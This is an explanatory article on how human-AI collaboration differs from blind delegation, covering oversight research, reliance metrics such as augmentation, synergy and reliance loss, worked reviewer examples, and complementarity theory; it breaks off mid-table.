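# Human-AI collaboration and blind delegation: how they differ and how studies tell them apart

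## What separates collaborating with an AI from blindly delegating to it

Human-AI collaboration is work in which a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to a judgement or a finished product. For example, a radiologist might read a scan alongside a program that marks suspicious areas, or an analyst might talk a report through with a chatbot. People also use the same systems to avoid the work, handing over the task and accepting whatever comes back, which is blind delegation. It is hard to tell the two apart by watching, since in both cases someone sits at a screen, reads a little and presses a button. The difference matters because AI systems still make mistakes, and someone has to be able to notice them.

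In collaboration, a person works back and forth with the AI and supplies knowledge, doubt and the final judgement. In informed delegation, the person hands the task over based on evidence of how often the AI is right, and matches the checks to the harm an error could do. In blind delegation, the person hands the task over and accepts the result without evidence that the AI is reliable and without a check that could catch its errors. These terms describe what people do, and the same person can do all three with the same chatbot on the same day.

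Long before chatbots, Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, imagined a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results while computers did the routine work in between. He had logged his own working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He expected the partnership to last perhaps 10 years or perhaps 500, until machines outdid the brain at most things.

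In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers who automate a plant leave the operator two jobs, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a novice when taking over, even though a failure demands more skill than usual. The operator must also judge whether the computer's decisions are right, which Bainbridge called an impossible task because engineers installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator can.

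*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own. Some parts of the argument apply better than others. Bainbridge's operator must watch a running process and may have only seconds to step in, and nobody can watch a nearly motionless display attentively for more than about half an hour. A lawyer with an AI-drafted contract can read it the next day, so limited attention is less of a problem for the lawyer than loss of skill. Both the operator and the lawyer still face the difficulty of checking the work of a system that may be better at the task than they are.

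### Co-intelligence, and Mollick's revision of it

Ethan Mollick, who teaches innovation and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, gave the collaborative way of working its popular name in his 2024 book *Co-Intelligence*. The book has four rules, which he explained in an interview with Stanford Seed (2024):

1. Always invite AI to the table. Nobody knows what the systems do well inside a particular job, so people have to find out by trying them on everything they can.
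2. Be the human in the loop. AI beats many people at parts of their jobs but not at the whole job, and at whatever someone does best, that person is almost certainly still ahead.
3. Treat AI like a person, and tell it what kind of person to be. Models trained on human language respond well to ordinary instructions, and without context they produce generic answers.
4. Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use.

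"Human in the loop" usually has a stricter meaning than Mollick gives it. Engineers and lawyers use it for an arrangement in which a person must review or approve what an AI does before it takes effect. Mollick uses it as advice about where to put one's effort, and that advice assumes the person is better than the AI at something that matters. His last rule weakens that assumption. If AI systems keep improving, people will outperform them on less and less of the work and will need a different reason to stay in the loop.

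In June 2026, Ethan Mollick wrote in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, a post on his newsletter One Useful Thing, that his book *Co-Intelligence* was not exactly out of date but described a world of chatbots, in which people went back and forth with an AI and added their own knowledge and scepticism. He added that coding agents had arrived in late 2025 and that AI now outperformed humans in some important areas. One of the new questions he raised was "When should you hand over the keys entirely?" He partly answered it in an interview published by Sana, *A case for friction, mentorship, and experimentation in the AI era*. He said that constant back-and-forth made sense when AI made many errors and needed close watching, but that it makes less sense once a model can do hours of work that independent judges often rate as highly as an expert's.

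Mollick both collaborates with AI and delegates to it. For his second book on AI, *Co-Existence*, he drafted every chapter himself, took feedback from AI readers, and had a group of models check his facts, but he still read every paper he cited. For the book's website, he gave an agent the manuscript and a few instructions, then suggested changes. When the book came out in October, Mollick (2026), in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, added the "conjurer" to the two types of AI user he had described in *Co-Intelligence*. "Centaurs" divide the work with AI, "cyborgs" blend their work with it, and conjurers summon agents, assign them work and evaluate the results. He added the type because "you can only be in so many loops at once". He calls conjuring the most powerful way to use AI, but warns that people lose control over how the AI gets its results.

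Collaborating with an AI requires judging its output, which a person can fail to do even in a long chat. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described long exchanges made up mostly of replies like "this did not work, fix this". That user stayed busy but judged almost nothing. Someone else might assign a task in one line and then test the result properly, which would not be blind delegation.

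### Five questions that tell the three apart

If the amount of conversation doesn't distinguish collaboration from blind delegation, other facts about the person's situation must. The answers to five questions largely determine which one it is.

| Question | Collaboration | Informed delegation | Blind delegation | What a required approval leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who forms the first judgement? | The person, or both in turn | Usually the AI | The AI | Whether the approver thought about the case before seeing the AI's answer |
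| What does the person know of the AI's reliability? | What close work with it has taught them | How often it is right on this kind of task | Nothing, or an impression | Whether the approver has ever seen an error rate |
| Could they detect an error? | Yes, from their own knowledge | Yes, where an error would be costly | No | Whether the approver's check could expose a mistake |
| Do they have the time and authority to reject the output? | Yes | Yes | Often neither | How many approvals are waiting, and what a refusal costs |
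| Do they learn how it turned out? | Often | Yes, and they update the error rate | Rarely | Whether anyone reports results back |

Organisations often answer worries about AI by adding an approval step. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain that a mandatory sign-off gives a person a causal role, since no decision takes effect without their signature, "however routine" it is. This does not establish whether the person has the capacities, information and authority to make the role meaningful. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop" because people use it to imply safety without examining what the human does. Bainbridge had already described a similar problem in industrial plants, which made operators keep a log to hold their attention. She observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they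 are".

Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision when they see it before forming their own, as Mitchell and colleagues note in their review of earlier research. Someone who starts from an AI's draft can still collaborate by examining it critically, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right than if they had worked the case out alone.

An AI's reliability is hard to judge because it can do well at some hard tasks and badly at some easy ones, a pattern Mollick and his co-authors named the "jagged frontier." Success at one task is therefore a poor guide to the next. People fall back on experience, like one interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* who checked the system's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. That may be sensible if the early checks could have revealed a failure, but even a long run of outputs that look fine doesn't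 show that the AI is reliable if nobody tested them properly.

In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people Python programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes returned correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes defective code that passed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. So people can feel that they are checking, and even visibly check, without being able to detect an error.

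Users with the time and authority to review an agent's work may still stop paying close attention to what they approve, because agents ask for permission again and again. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the quantity of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before any single piece is beyond an expert's understanding, and concludes that approval without comprehension is meaningless. That is too strong as a general rule. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points to formal proofs and formal verification of code, where automatic checking lets people delegate without trusting whoever did the work. A mathematician can accept a machine-checked proof without following every line, provided someone has confirmed that it proves the intended theorem. No such checker exists for a legal brief or a diagnosis, so the rule seems about right there.

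People forget to ask whether they ever learn how the AI's work turned out. Bainbridge argued that people develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on whether it was effective. Another interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* became more careful after discovering that an AI had cited an article that did not exist.

Philosophical work on oversight has produced a similar list. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight, each necessary and together sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) puts these more plainly as being able to influence the system, knowing enough about it and about the consequences of stepping in, staying attentive, and wanting to do the job well. The five questions cover motive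 less, but a reviewer with every other advantage will still approve work without properly checking it if they don't care about doing the job well.

StrongDM, a small security software company that Mollick described in the Sana interview, is a hard case to classify. It set up a "dark factory" where no human may write or read the code. People supply the plans, AI testers attack the result using imitation versions of programs such as Slack and Gmail, and a person decides whether to ship it. Mollick thinks this goes too far. The approver hasn't read the code, but reading is only one way to check it. The delegation is informed if the company knows how often faults slip past the AI testers and that rate is low enough for security software, but blind if the company has never found out.

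### When delegation saves time

In *Management as AI superpower*, an earlier post on One Useful Thing, Mollick proposed a rule for deciding when to delegate. The user weighs how long the task takes by hand, how likely the AI is to produce acceptable work, and how long it takes to request, wait for and evaluate the output.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, while prompting the AI and checking its answer takes 10. The AI succeeds 70% of the time, and the person redoes the failures by hand. Every task takes the first 10 minutes and three in ten take another 60, so the expected time is 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 28 minutes, less than half the time by hand. Delegation would save time as long as the AI succeeded more than one time in six.

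All of this assumes that the check catches every failure. If it catches only half, the person redoes 15% of the tasks, the expected time drops to 19 minutes, and 15% of the final outputs are wrong. With no check, the time falls below 10 minutes and 30% are wrong. Worse checking therefore makes delegation appear to save more time, and a manager who counts only hours will conclude that careless workers are more productive.

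Mollick's illustration uses GDPval, an OpenAI test that compared AI models with experienced professionals. The tasks took experts seven hours on average, checking the AI's version took an hour, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model matched or beat the professionals 72% of the time on average. Mollick puts the average saving at three hours. Accounting only for the hour of checking would leave a saving of about four hours, so his figure allows roughly another hour for prompting and waiting. But experts judged the results. Someone who delegates because they lack that expertise gets the same success rate but is much worse at checking the work.

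In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) mathematically model how a worker chooses whether to delegate tasks to an AI and check its output. In their illustrative case, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A worker who delegates everything, catches every AI error and redoes those tasks gets about 91% right, compared with 65% for one who catches no errors. To do no worse than working alone, the worker has to catch roughly 38% of the AI's errors. In the model, a worker who bears the effort of checking but only some of the consequences of failure may rationally skip the check, even without laziness or bias. A tiny difference in skill at spotting errors can also change a worker's choice from careful checking to none. Because these results come from a model, they don't show how many workers are in that position.

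Accepting an AI's output without checking it is sometimes right. An error rate of 30% hardly matters when the AI is suggesting names for a newsletter, but it would be catastrophic if the AI were calculating drug doses. Two people may both skip the check, but only someone who knows the error rate can tell whether that is safe for the task.

### Words for the results

Researchers use *augmentation* when a person with AI performs better than the person alone. *Synergy*, which many authors call complementarity, requires the person with AI to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. If a doctor gets 70% of cases right, an AI gets 85%, and the doctor using the AI gets 80%, that is augmentation without synergy, because the AI alone is still more accurate. Some writers use "augmentation" differently. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, reserves it for a design philosophy, dating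 to the engineer Douglas Engelbart in 1962, that treats the computer as a tool under human control, whereas Licklider had pictured something closer to a colleague. A system built on that philosophy may or may not improve anyone's performance.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Rubber-stamping* is formal approval that the reviewer would have given whatever the AI's output. The two often occur together, but a biased reviewer may think hard about a case and still give the AI's answer too much weight, while a reviewer who rubber-stamps may doubt the output and approve it anyway because many more cases are waiting. Rubber-stamping is also hard to detect in ordinary records, because they don't show what the reviewer would have done with a different output. If the AI's outputs are all correct, a reviewer who studies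 every file and one who opens none will record the same approvals.

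## How to measure whether a person's judgement improves with AI

Approval records can't show whether AI improves someone's judgement, so researchers have to set up a comparison. A full evaluation compares people working alone, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI, all on comparable cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) set out to compare these three systems in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Some studies omit one of the three, which limits what researchers can conclude from them.

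### What goes missing with each arm

Suppose people get 70 of 100 cases right alone and 83 with an AI. A study that compared only these two conditions would report a gain of 13 points. If the AI gets 80 right by itself, people could have gained 10 of those points by copying it, but the study would not show this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives examples of research that checks only whether people do better with AI than alone.

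The two-arm design is common in "human uplift studies", which measure how much access to AI changes what people can do. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies, 15 of which randomly gave some participants AI access and withheld it from others. The design suits a question like whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon, where it hardly matters who does the thinking, but not a question about the person's judgement.

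Leaving out the person-alone arm is just as bad. Suppose reviewers would score 90 unaided but score 83 with the AI, which scores 80 alone. Using the AI made the reviewers worse, but a study without the person-alone arm would show only that they improved on the AI's score. Researchers who test people and AI separately, but never together, can only guess at the joint score.

It is also hard to control the conditions in each arm of a study. Paskov and colleagues' experts worried that control participants can easily get access to a chatbot, that companies update their models mid-study, and that users keep getting better at working with AI. Results in the AI-alone arm also depend on how researchers pose the questions. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, point out that leaderboards often make a model answer with a single letter, whereas a chatbot user lets it write out its reasoning.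 A model may score badly when it has to answer in an unnatural format, which makes a person working with it seem to add more than they do.

### One hundred cases

The separate scores also don't measure how much the person's errors overlap with the AI's. For example, suppose a reviewer called Maya and an AI first answer 100 yes-or-no cases separately. Maya then sees the AI's answers and makes the final decisions.

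| Who is right at first | Cases | Cases in which Maya ends up with the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | They already agree |
| Only Maya | 12 | 7 |
| Only the AI | 22 | 20 |
| Neither | 8 | They already agree |

Maya alone scores 58 + 12 = 70 and the AI alone scores 58 + 22 = 80. Because the questions are yes-or-no, she and the AI give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so they disagree only on the 34 cases where exactly one of them is right. If she keeps the answers they agree on, her final score can range from 58, if she picks the wrong answer in all 34 cases, to 92, if she picks the right one in all of them.

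Her actual choices give her 58 + 20 + 5 = 83, an augmentation of 13 points and a synergy of 3. On 100 cases, 3 points is weak evidence that she adds anything. She overruled the AI seven times and was right five times, but with an even chance of being right each time, she would do at least that well about 23% of the time. A real study would need many more cases.

### Where the missing points went

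Maya's score is nine points below the perfect score of 92. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use statistical decision theory to work out which kind of mistake lost her those points. They treat her as choosing between her own earlier answer and the AI's while she can see the case file.

1. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which she adopts the AI's answer. Agreements don't count, because nobody can tell whose answer she followed. Maya's level is 27/34, or 79%.
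2. The *rational baseline* is the best expected score for someone who must always follow the same recommender, without looking at individual cases. It equals the better of the two solo scores, 80.
3. The *rational benchmark* is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees each case and both answers, knows how often each recommender is right on cases like it, and always picks the better bet. Here it is 92, so combining the two recommenders can add at most 12 points to the baseline.
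4. The *appropriate reliance level* is the ideal decision-maker's own, 22/34 or 65%. Maya is above it, so she over-relies on the AI.
5. To find the *reliance loss*, imagine that the ideal decision-maker also had to adopt the AI's answer 27 times. They would take the 22 right answers and then 5 wrong ones, and score 87. The drop from 92 to 87 is 5 of the 12 available points.
6. The *discrimination loss* is the drop from 87 to Maya's 83. She adopted as many answers as this constrained ideal, but she turned down two right ones and took two extra wrong ones in their place. That cost her another 4 of the 12 points.

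The remaining 3 points are her synergy.

The ideal score of 92 assumes that the case information shows who is right in every disagreement, which it rarely does. Suppose it only lets us sort the 34 disagreements into 24 that look routine, where the AI is right 20 times, and 10 that look odd, where Maya is right 8 times. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on the routine cases and Maya on the odd ones, and would score 58 + 20 + 8 = 86. That is only 6 points above the AI alone, so Maya has gained half of the available points instead of a quarter. With real data, Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the ideal score by assuming that the ideal decision-maker could have foreseen the observed outcomes, as the figure of 92 does. They calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases.

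They applied the method to an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants achieved synergy, but only a small part of what was possible. They relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions.

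Warning such people to trust the AI less would not help much and could do harm. If Maya cut her adoptions from 27 to the ideal 22 by dropping five at random, she would lose more right answers than wrong ones, and her expected score would fall from 83 to about 80.6. She can't recover the 5 points of reliance loss unless she also gets better at seeing which answers to drop. Guo and colleagues accept that a remedy for one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

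### The usual definition of appropriate reliance

Most researchers use a simpler standard, under which people rely appropriately on AI if they accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance in roughly this way. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) still describes relying on AI this way as a widely accepted sign of effective human-AI interaction.

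Guo and colleagues object that this standard can lead to contradictions. Suppose another reviewer, Tom, starts with the same unaided answers as Maya. He adopts the AI's answer in 15 of the 22 cases where only the AI is right and in 8 of the 12 where only he is right, and scores 77. Copying the AI would have given him 80, so he seems to rely on it too little. But he accepted wrong advice eight times and rejected right advice only seven times, so by the usual definition his main fault is over-reliance. The contradiction disappears if we separate the points he lost by adopting too many answers from those he lost by adopting the wrong ones. He lost one point because he adopted 23 answers when the ideal was 22, and another 14 because he can't tell good advice from bad.

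The usual standard also judges people's decisions using information they didn't have at the time. A doctor who follows an AI that is right on 95% of similar cases will sometimes follow it into an error, and the standard counts that as over-reliance, even though ignoring the AI would have been foolish. The standard also ignores how much the choice matters. Picking the wrong adviser matters little when the two are about equally likely to be right, but a great deal when one is far better. Taken literally, the standard even counts the eight cases where Maya and the AI were both wrong as over-reliance, although she had given the same answers before she saw the AI's.

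The usual standard is easy to apply because a researcher needs only the AI's advice, the final answer and the correct answer. Guo and colleagues' benchmark requires an estimate of what an ideal decision-maker could have worked out from the case. Their method also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's. But two parties who exchange information can arrive at an answer that neither proposed, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. This often happens when someone drafts a report with a chatbot, which makes Guo and colleagues' method hard to apply to such work.

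### Better scores without judgement

A reviewer who started with the same answers as Maya and adopted every AI answer without opening a file would score 80. That augmentation of 10 points would count as a success in a two-arm study, even though the reviewer exercised no judgement. Even a reviewer who adopted 27 of the 34 disputed answers at random would average about 78.

| Reviewer | Score | Augmentation | Synergy | Reliance level | Points lost to reliance | Points lost to discrimination |
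|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 83 | 13 | 3 | 79% | 5 | 4 |
| Tom | 77 | 7 | −3 | 68% | 1 | 14 |
| Copies every AI answer | 80 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 12 | 0 |
| Adopts 27 at random | 78 | 8 | −2 | 79% | 5 | 9 |

A researcher therefore cannot distinguish collaboration from rubber-stamping by measuring augmentation alone. Tom gains less from the AI than someone who accepts all its answers without looking at the files, even though he may think hard about every file. The person who accepts everything has no discrimination loss, but only because they never try to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

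Synergy is better evidence of judgement, because a person can beat the AI only by sometimes overruling it correctly. But a lack of synergy doesn't prove that someone is rubber-stamping the AI's answers, as Tom's case shows. Even Maya's 3 points show only that she chose well when she could see the AI's answers. Finding out whether she would now do better unaided takes a later test without the AI.

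### Design choices that change the answer

Researchers can calculate a reliance level only if they know what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. Most researchers ask for this initial judgement. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made their decisions in more than one step. Counting agreements instead can overstate reliance, because the person might have made the same decision without the AI. In a trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues ran at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge agreed with about 76% of an algorithm's recommendations after seeing them, but the judge's decisions also matched about 70% of the recommendations in cases where the court had withheld them. Because the court withheld recommendations at random, the trial shows the algorithm's average influence, but not which decisions it changed.

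Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's may change how they behave, though. Chang and colleagues suspected this, and thought that people in real life usually go straight to the AI, so they ran their study with and without this step. Guo and colleagues found signs of the effect in an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, whose participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. A study that always asks first may therefore make people's reliance on AI at work look better than it is.

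The AI's error rate in the test matters even more. If the numbers in the example are swapped, so that only Maya is right on 22 cases and only the AI is right on 12, she scores 80 alone and the AI scores 70. If she still accepts right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, she will score about 78 with the AI, and the augmentation of 13 becomes a loss of 2. Researchers who fill a test with AI errors to see whether people catch them therefore can't assume the result will hold where the AI errs less often.

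The error rate also limits how much synergy is possible. Lai and Tan had people spot fake hotel reviews with an AI that was much better at the task. Guo and colleagues calculated that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers, so the experiment was unlikely to show synergy. Bansal and colleagues deliberately used an AI about as accurate as their participants.

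Pay affects how much effort participants have reason to make. Chang and colleagues paid participants $5.00 plus $0.10 for each correct answer, so that they would try as hard as someone with a real question. At that rate, Maya would earn only 30 cents more over 100 cases than someone who copied every AI answer, so a participant might reasonably decide to copy. Larger bonuses would not necessarily help, since *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites evidence that bonuses do not uniformly improve performance. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) calls for researchers to standardize how they design and document payment schemes, which would at least let readers see how much more participants could earn by thinking.

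Researchers also have to choose whether to tell participants the outcomes. If Maya never learns them, she can't discover that the AI is right in 22 of their 34 disagreements, and the experiment tests only her first impression of it. If she does learn them, her later answers partly measure how fast she learns, so researchers should report early and late cases separately. Many jobs give feedback slowly or not at all, so neither design suits every purpose.

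Researchers can also ask how sure people are. Someone who says they are 70% sure and is right 70% of the time knows how far to trust their own answers. If using AI raised their accuracy to 83% and their confidence to 95%, they would make better decisions but be worse at knowing when to seek a second opinion. The result can also depend on the form of the answer. Participants in the re-arrest experiment gave both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction. When Guo and colleagues scored the probabilities, people with AI did better than people alone, but the two did about equally well on the yes-or-no predictions.

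Accuracy scores don't account for time. Ferrario and colleagues criticize the usual definition of synergy for ignoring both the size of the gain and what it took to achieve it. If Maya spends five minutes on each of 100 cases and gets three more right than the AI would have alone, each extra correct answer takes her nearly three hours. That would be time well spent on cancer scans, but absurd for hotel reviews.

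Sometimes nobody ever learns the right answer. When a judge imposes cash bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have offended if released without it, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues get round part of it by randomising which cases come with a recommendation. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without recommendations, judges release 700 people, of whom 100 offend and 600 do not. With recommendations they release 750, of whom 120 offend and 630 do not. The judges also make an unknown number of mistakes by imposing bail on people who would have behaved well. That number is everyone who would have behaved well, minus those of them whom the judges released. Thanks to randomisation, the total who would have behaved well is about the same in both groups, so it cancels out of the comparison. With recommendations, judges release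 20 more people who offend and 30 more who don't, which makes 10 fewer mistakes, even though nobody knows how many mistakes either group made in all. (In the real trial the recommendations made no significant difference.)

Used alone, the algorithm would have released some people on whom the judge imposed bail. Nobody can observe how those people would have behaved if released, so Ben-Michael and colleagues can only put upper and lower limits on the algorithm's accuracy.

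Open-ended work may have no single right answer. *Kolab* (2026), a collection of screen recordings of professionals working with AI agents, instead uses experts' ratings of the output and of their satisfaction with the collaboration. These ratings are expensive and aren't available when people use the agents in practice.

Asking people whether the AI helped them is easier, but it does not show whether their judgement improved. The person who copied every answer got 10 more cases right, and could truthfully say yes. Similarly, Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Of the 22 experiments in their review, 20 included subjective measures as well as objective ones.

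### Benchmarks for people and AI together

AI companies mostly compare models on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that models attempt alone. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should increasingly use "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve the tasks together. They think that testing models without people steers developers towards replacing people and can't directly measure qualities like helpfulness.

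Haupt and Brynjolfsson's project page at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI should not be an imitation game*, treats performance as a function of computing budget and minutes of human time. The proposal covers all three arms, because setting either input to zero gives one of the solo arms and using both gives the combined arm. They also ask how much each extra minute of human time adds, which is the question raised by Maya's three hours per case. They acknowledge that human studies are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that there is not yet a widely trusted simulated human to replace participants. They are still preparing their own evaluations.

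Chang and colleagues tested people with and without AI on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark for language models. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with one of two chatbots, which they could talk to however they liked. The models also answered every question alone. A model's accuracy when working alone was a poor predictor of how well people did with it. The researchers also used the conversations to train a simulated user, which could make testing people and AI together cheaper, though the simulation would still need regular checks against real people.

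Other groups have written new tasks. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses programming problems chosen to be hard for either people or AI to solve alone. Luo and colleagues kept a problem only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its versions and several leading models solved at most 10% each. People alone passed 18.89% of the tasks, the best AI alone passed 0.67%, and people with AI passed 31.11%. This is synergy, because people with AI did better than either alone, but the AI alone scored so low that the result amounts to augmentation, meaning that people did better with AI than without it. The result applies to the models of July 2025, and Luo and colleagues expect some of the tasks to stop needing a person as agents improve. Average time also fell from 3,203 to 2,791 seconds with AI, but this partly reflects the higher pass rate, because they counted each failed attempt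 as a full hour.

Several benchmarks suggest that the AI that performs best alone may not be the best partner. In *CollabSkill* (2026), 93 workers completed 386 sessions with AI agents on tasks from their own occupations, and a statistical rating system separated each worker's skill from the agent's. The coding agent Claude Code ranked first, whereas OpenAI's Codex led on benchmarks without people. *RealCLI* (2026), which tested agents that work through a computer's command line, found that agents that were similarly successful at the tasks could collaborate differently. Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues (2026) report in *CentaurBench* that, on five of seven tasks, the model that did the work best was not the best assistant. But the "worker" was a weaker AI model, and AI judges scored the results, so the experiment shows nothing directly about human judgement.

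Joint benchmarks mainly rank AI systems, and a high joint score may be weak evidence of the users' judgement. For example, one AI might score 90 alone and have users who copy every answer, while another scores 80 alone and has users who reach 88 by overruling it well. A leaderboard of joint scores would rank the first AI higher, which suits a buyer who only wants accurate answers. To find out whether users exercised any judgement, the buyer would also need each AI's solo score and a record of when users correctly overruled it.

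## Theory: when a person and an AI can do better than either alone

Maya beat the AI in the example above because she alone was right on 12 cases, and the files gave her some idea of which ones they were. A pair can achieve synergy by choosing between two answers only if each party is right on some cases where the other is wrong, and something indicates which cases those are. The second condition is usually harder to meet.

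### Different mistakes

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) models a person who weighs their own prediction against an algorithm's. In one example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctors are off by 0.75 of a grade on average and the algorithm by 0.5, but the doctors and the algorithm do well on different patients.

| Patients | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on the doctor's view | Error together |
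|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Second half | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| All | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The combined error of 0.45 is lower than either party's, but only because the doctor relies on the algorithm for the right patients. Always giving both views equal weight would produce an error of 0.625, and swapping the two weights would raise it to 0.80, which is worse than the doctor working alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that synergy is impossible if the weight never changes, or if one party does at least as well as the other on every kind of case.

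They also give an exact condition. Let *h* and *a* be the person's and the algorithm's errors on a given kind of case, *H* and *A* their averages, and *w* the weight on the person's view. If the algorithm is better on average, the pair achieves synergy when

(*H* − *A*) × average *w* < covariance of *w* with (*a* − *h*).

The left side is the loss from giving any weight to the less accurate party, here 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The right side is the gain from giving that weight in the right cases, here 0.175. The pair beats the algorithm by the difference, 0.05.

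Synergy is possible even when the person and the AI find the same cases hard. In another example, both do worse on the first half of the patients, but the doctor is almost perfect on the second half and the algorithm isn't, and the combined error is again 0.45. A better average can hide worse results for some patients. Those in the second half of the table would be better off with the doctor alone, whose error rises from 0.35 to 0.46 with the algorithm's help. In this model, synergy always leaves at least one kind of case no better off than with the person alone.

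People and machines seem to make fairly different mistakes, at least on images. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compared how 145 people and several image-recognition programs classified distorted photographs. The underlying scores of a person and a program had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people or two programs. A statistical model that combined a person's answers with a program's could therefore beat one that combined the answers of two people or two programs, provided the person and the program were about equally accurate. Steyvers and colleagues call this complementarity, but it is a different test from synergy, and a statistical model made the final decisions.

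### Counting the times a person overrules the AI

For yes-or-no decisions, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, by Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, gives a condition that is easier to check. Suppose the pair always keeps an answer they agree on. They achieve synergy if and only if two things hold:

- *Human Correction*: when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right.
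- *Algorithmic Correction*: when the final decision follows the AI against the person, the person is wrong more often than right.

Maya's synergy of 3 points is her five right overrulings minus her two wrong ones. Her augmentation of 13 is the 20 times she was right to give way to the AI minus the 7 times she was wrong to do so. The theorem is therefore little more than arithmetic, and it doesn't explain what makes someone good at overruling an AI. But it does give organisations something simple to count, namely right and wrong overrulings. If the AI is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough by itself for synergy, so a reviewer adds accuracy only if more than half of their overrulings are right.

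Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions on seven clinical datasets in which clinicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. They found synergy in three, and in each of these the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and the Human Correction condition failed. They attribute this to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less likely to correct it.

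Their own counts don't fit that explanation well. In those four datasets, clinicians kept their original answer in about 74% of disagreements. With knee scans, they kept it in 440 of 507 disagreements, and the AI was right in 238 of those 440. These clinicians overruled the AI too often, and telling them to be more sceptical of it would probably have made their results worse.

### Why confidence is not enough

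The obvious way to settle a disagreement is to go with whoever is more confident. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a version of this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini model and more than 420 members of the public, on questions that ranged from general knowledge to spotting deception. The AI alone got 68.9% right. On another 8.9% of questions the AI was wrong and the people were right, so a perfect referee could have reached about 78%. Sending questions to people when the AI was unsure reached only 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. (Specialists would probably have rescued more of the technical questions than these participants did.)

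Better confidence scores would help, but even perfectly calibrated ones would not guarantee that a person and an AI do better together than alone. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the cases they give a 70% chance turn out positive. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider every fixed rule that turns the probabilities of two or more calibrated parties into a yes or a no, such as averaging the probabilities or following the more confident party. They prove that unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it is less accurate than the least accurate party in some situation.

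Suppose a person and an AI each judge 15 cases at two clinics. They give the same probabilities at both clinics, but the outcomes differ.

| Person says | AI says | Cases | Positive at clinic A | Positive at clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
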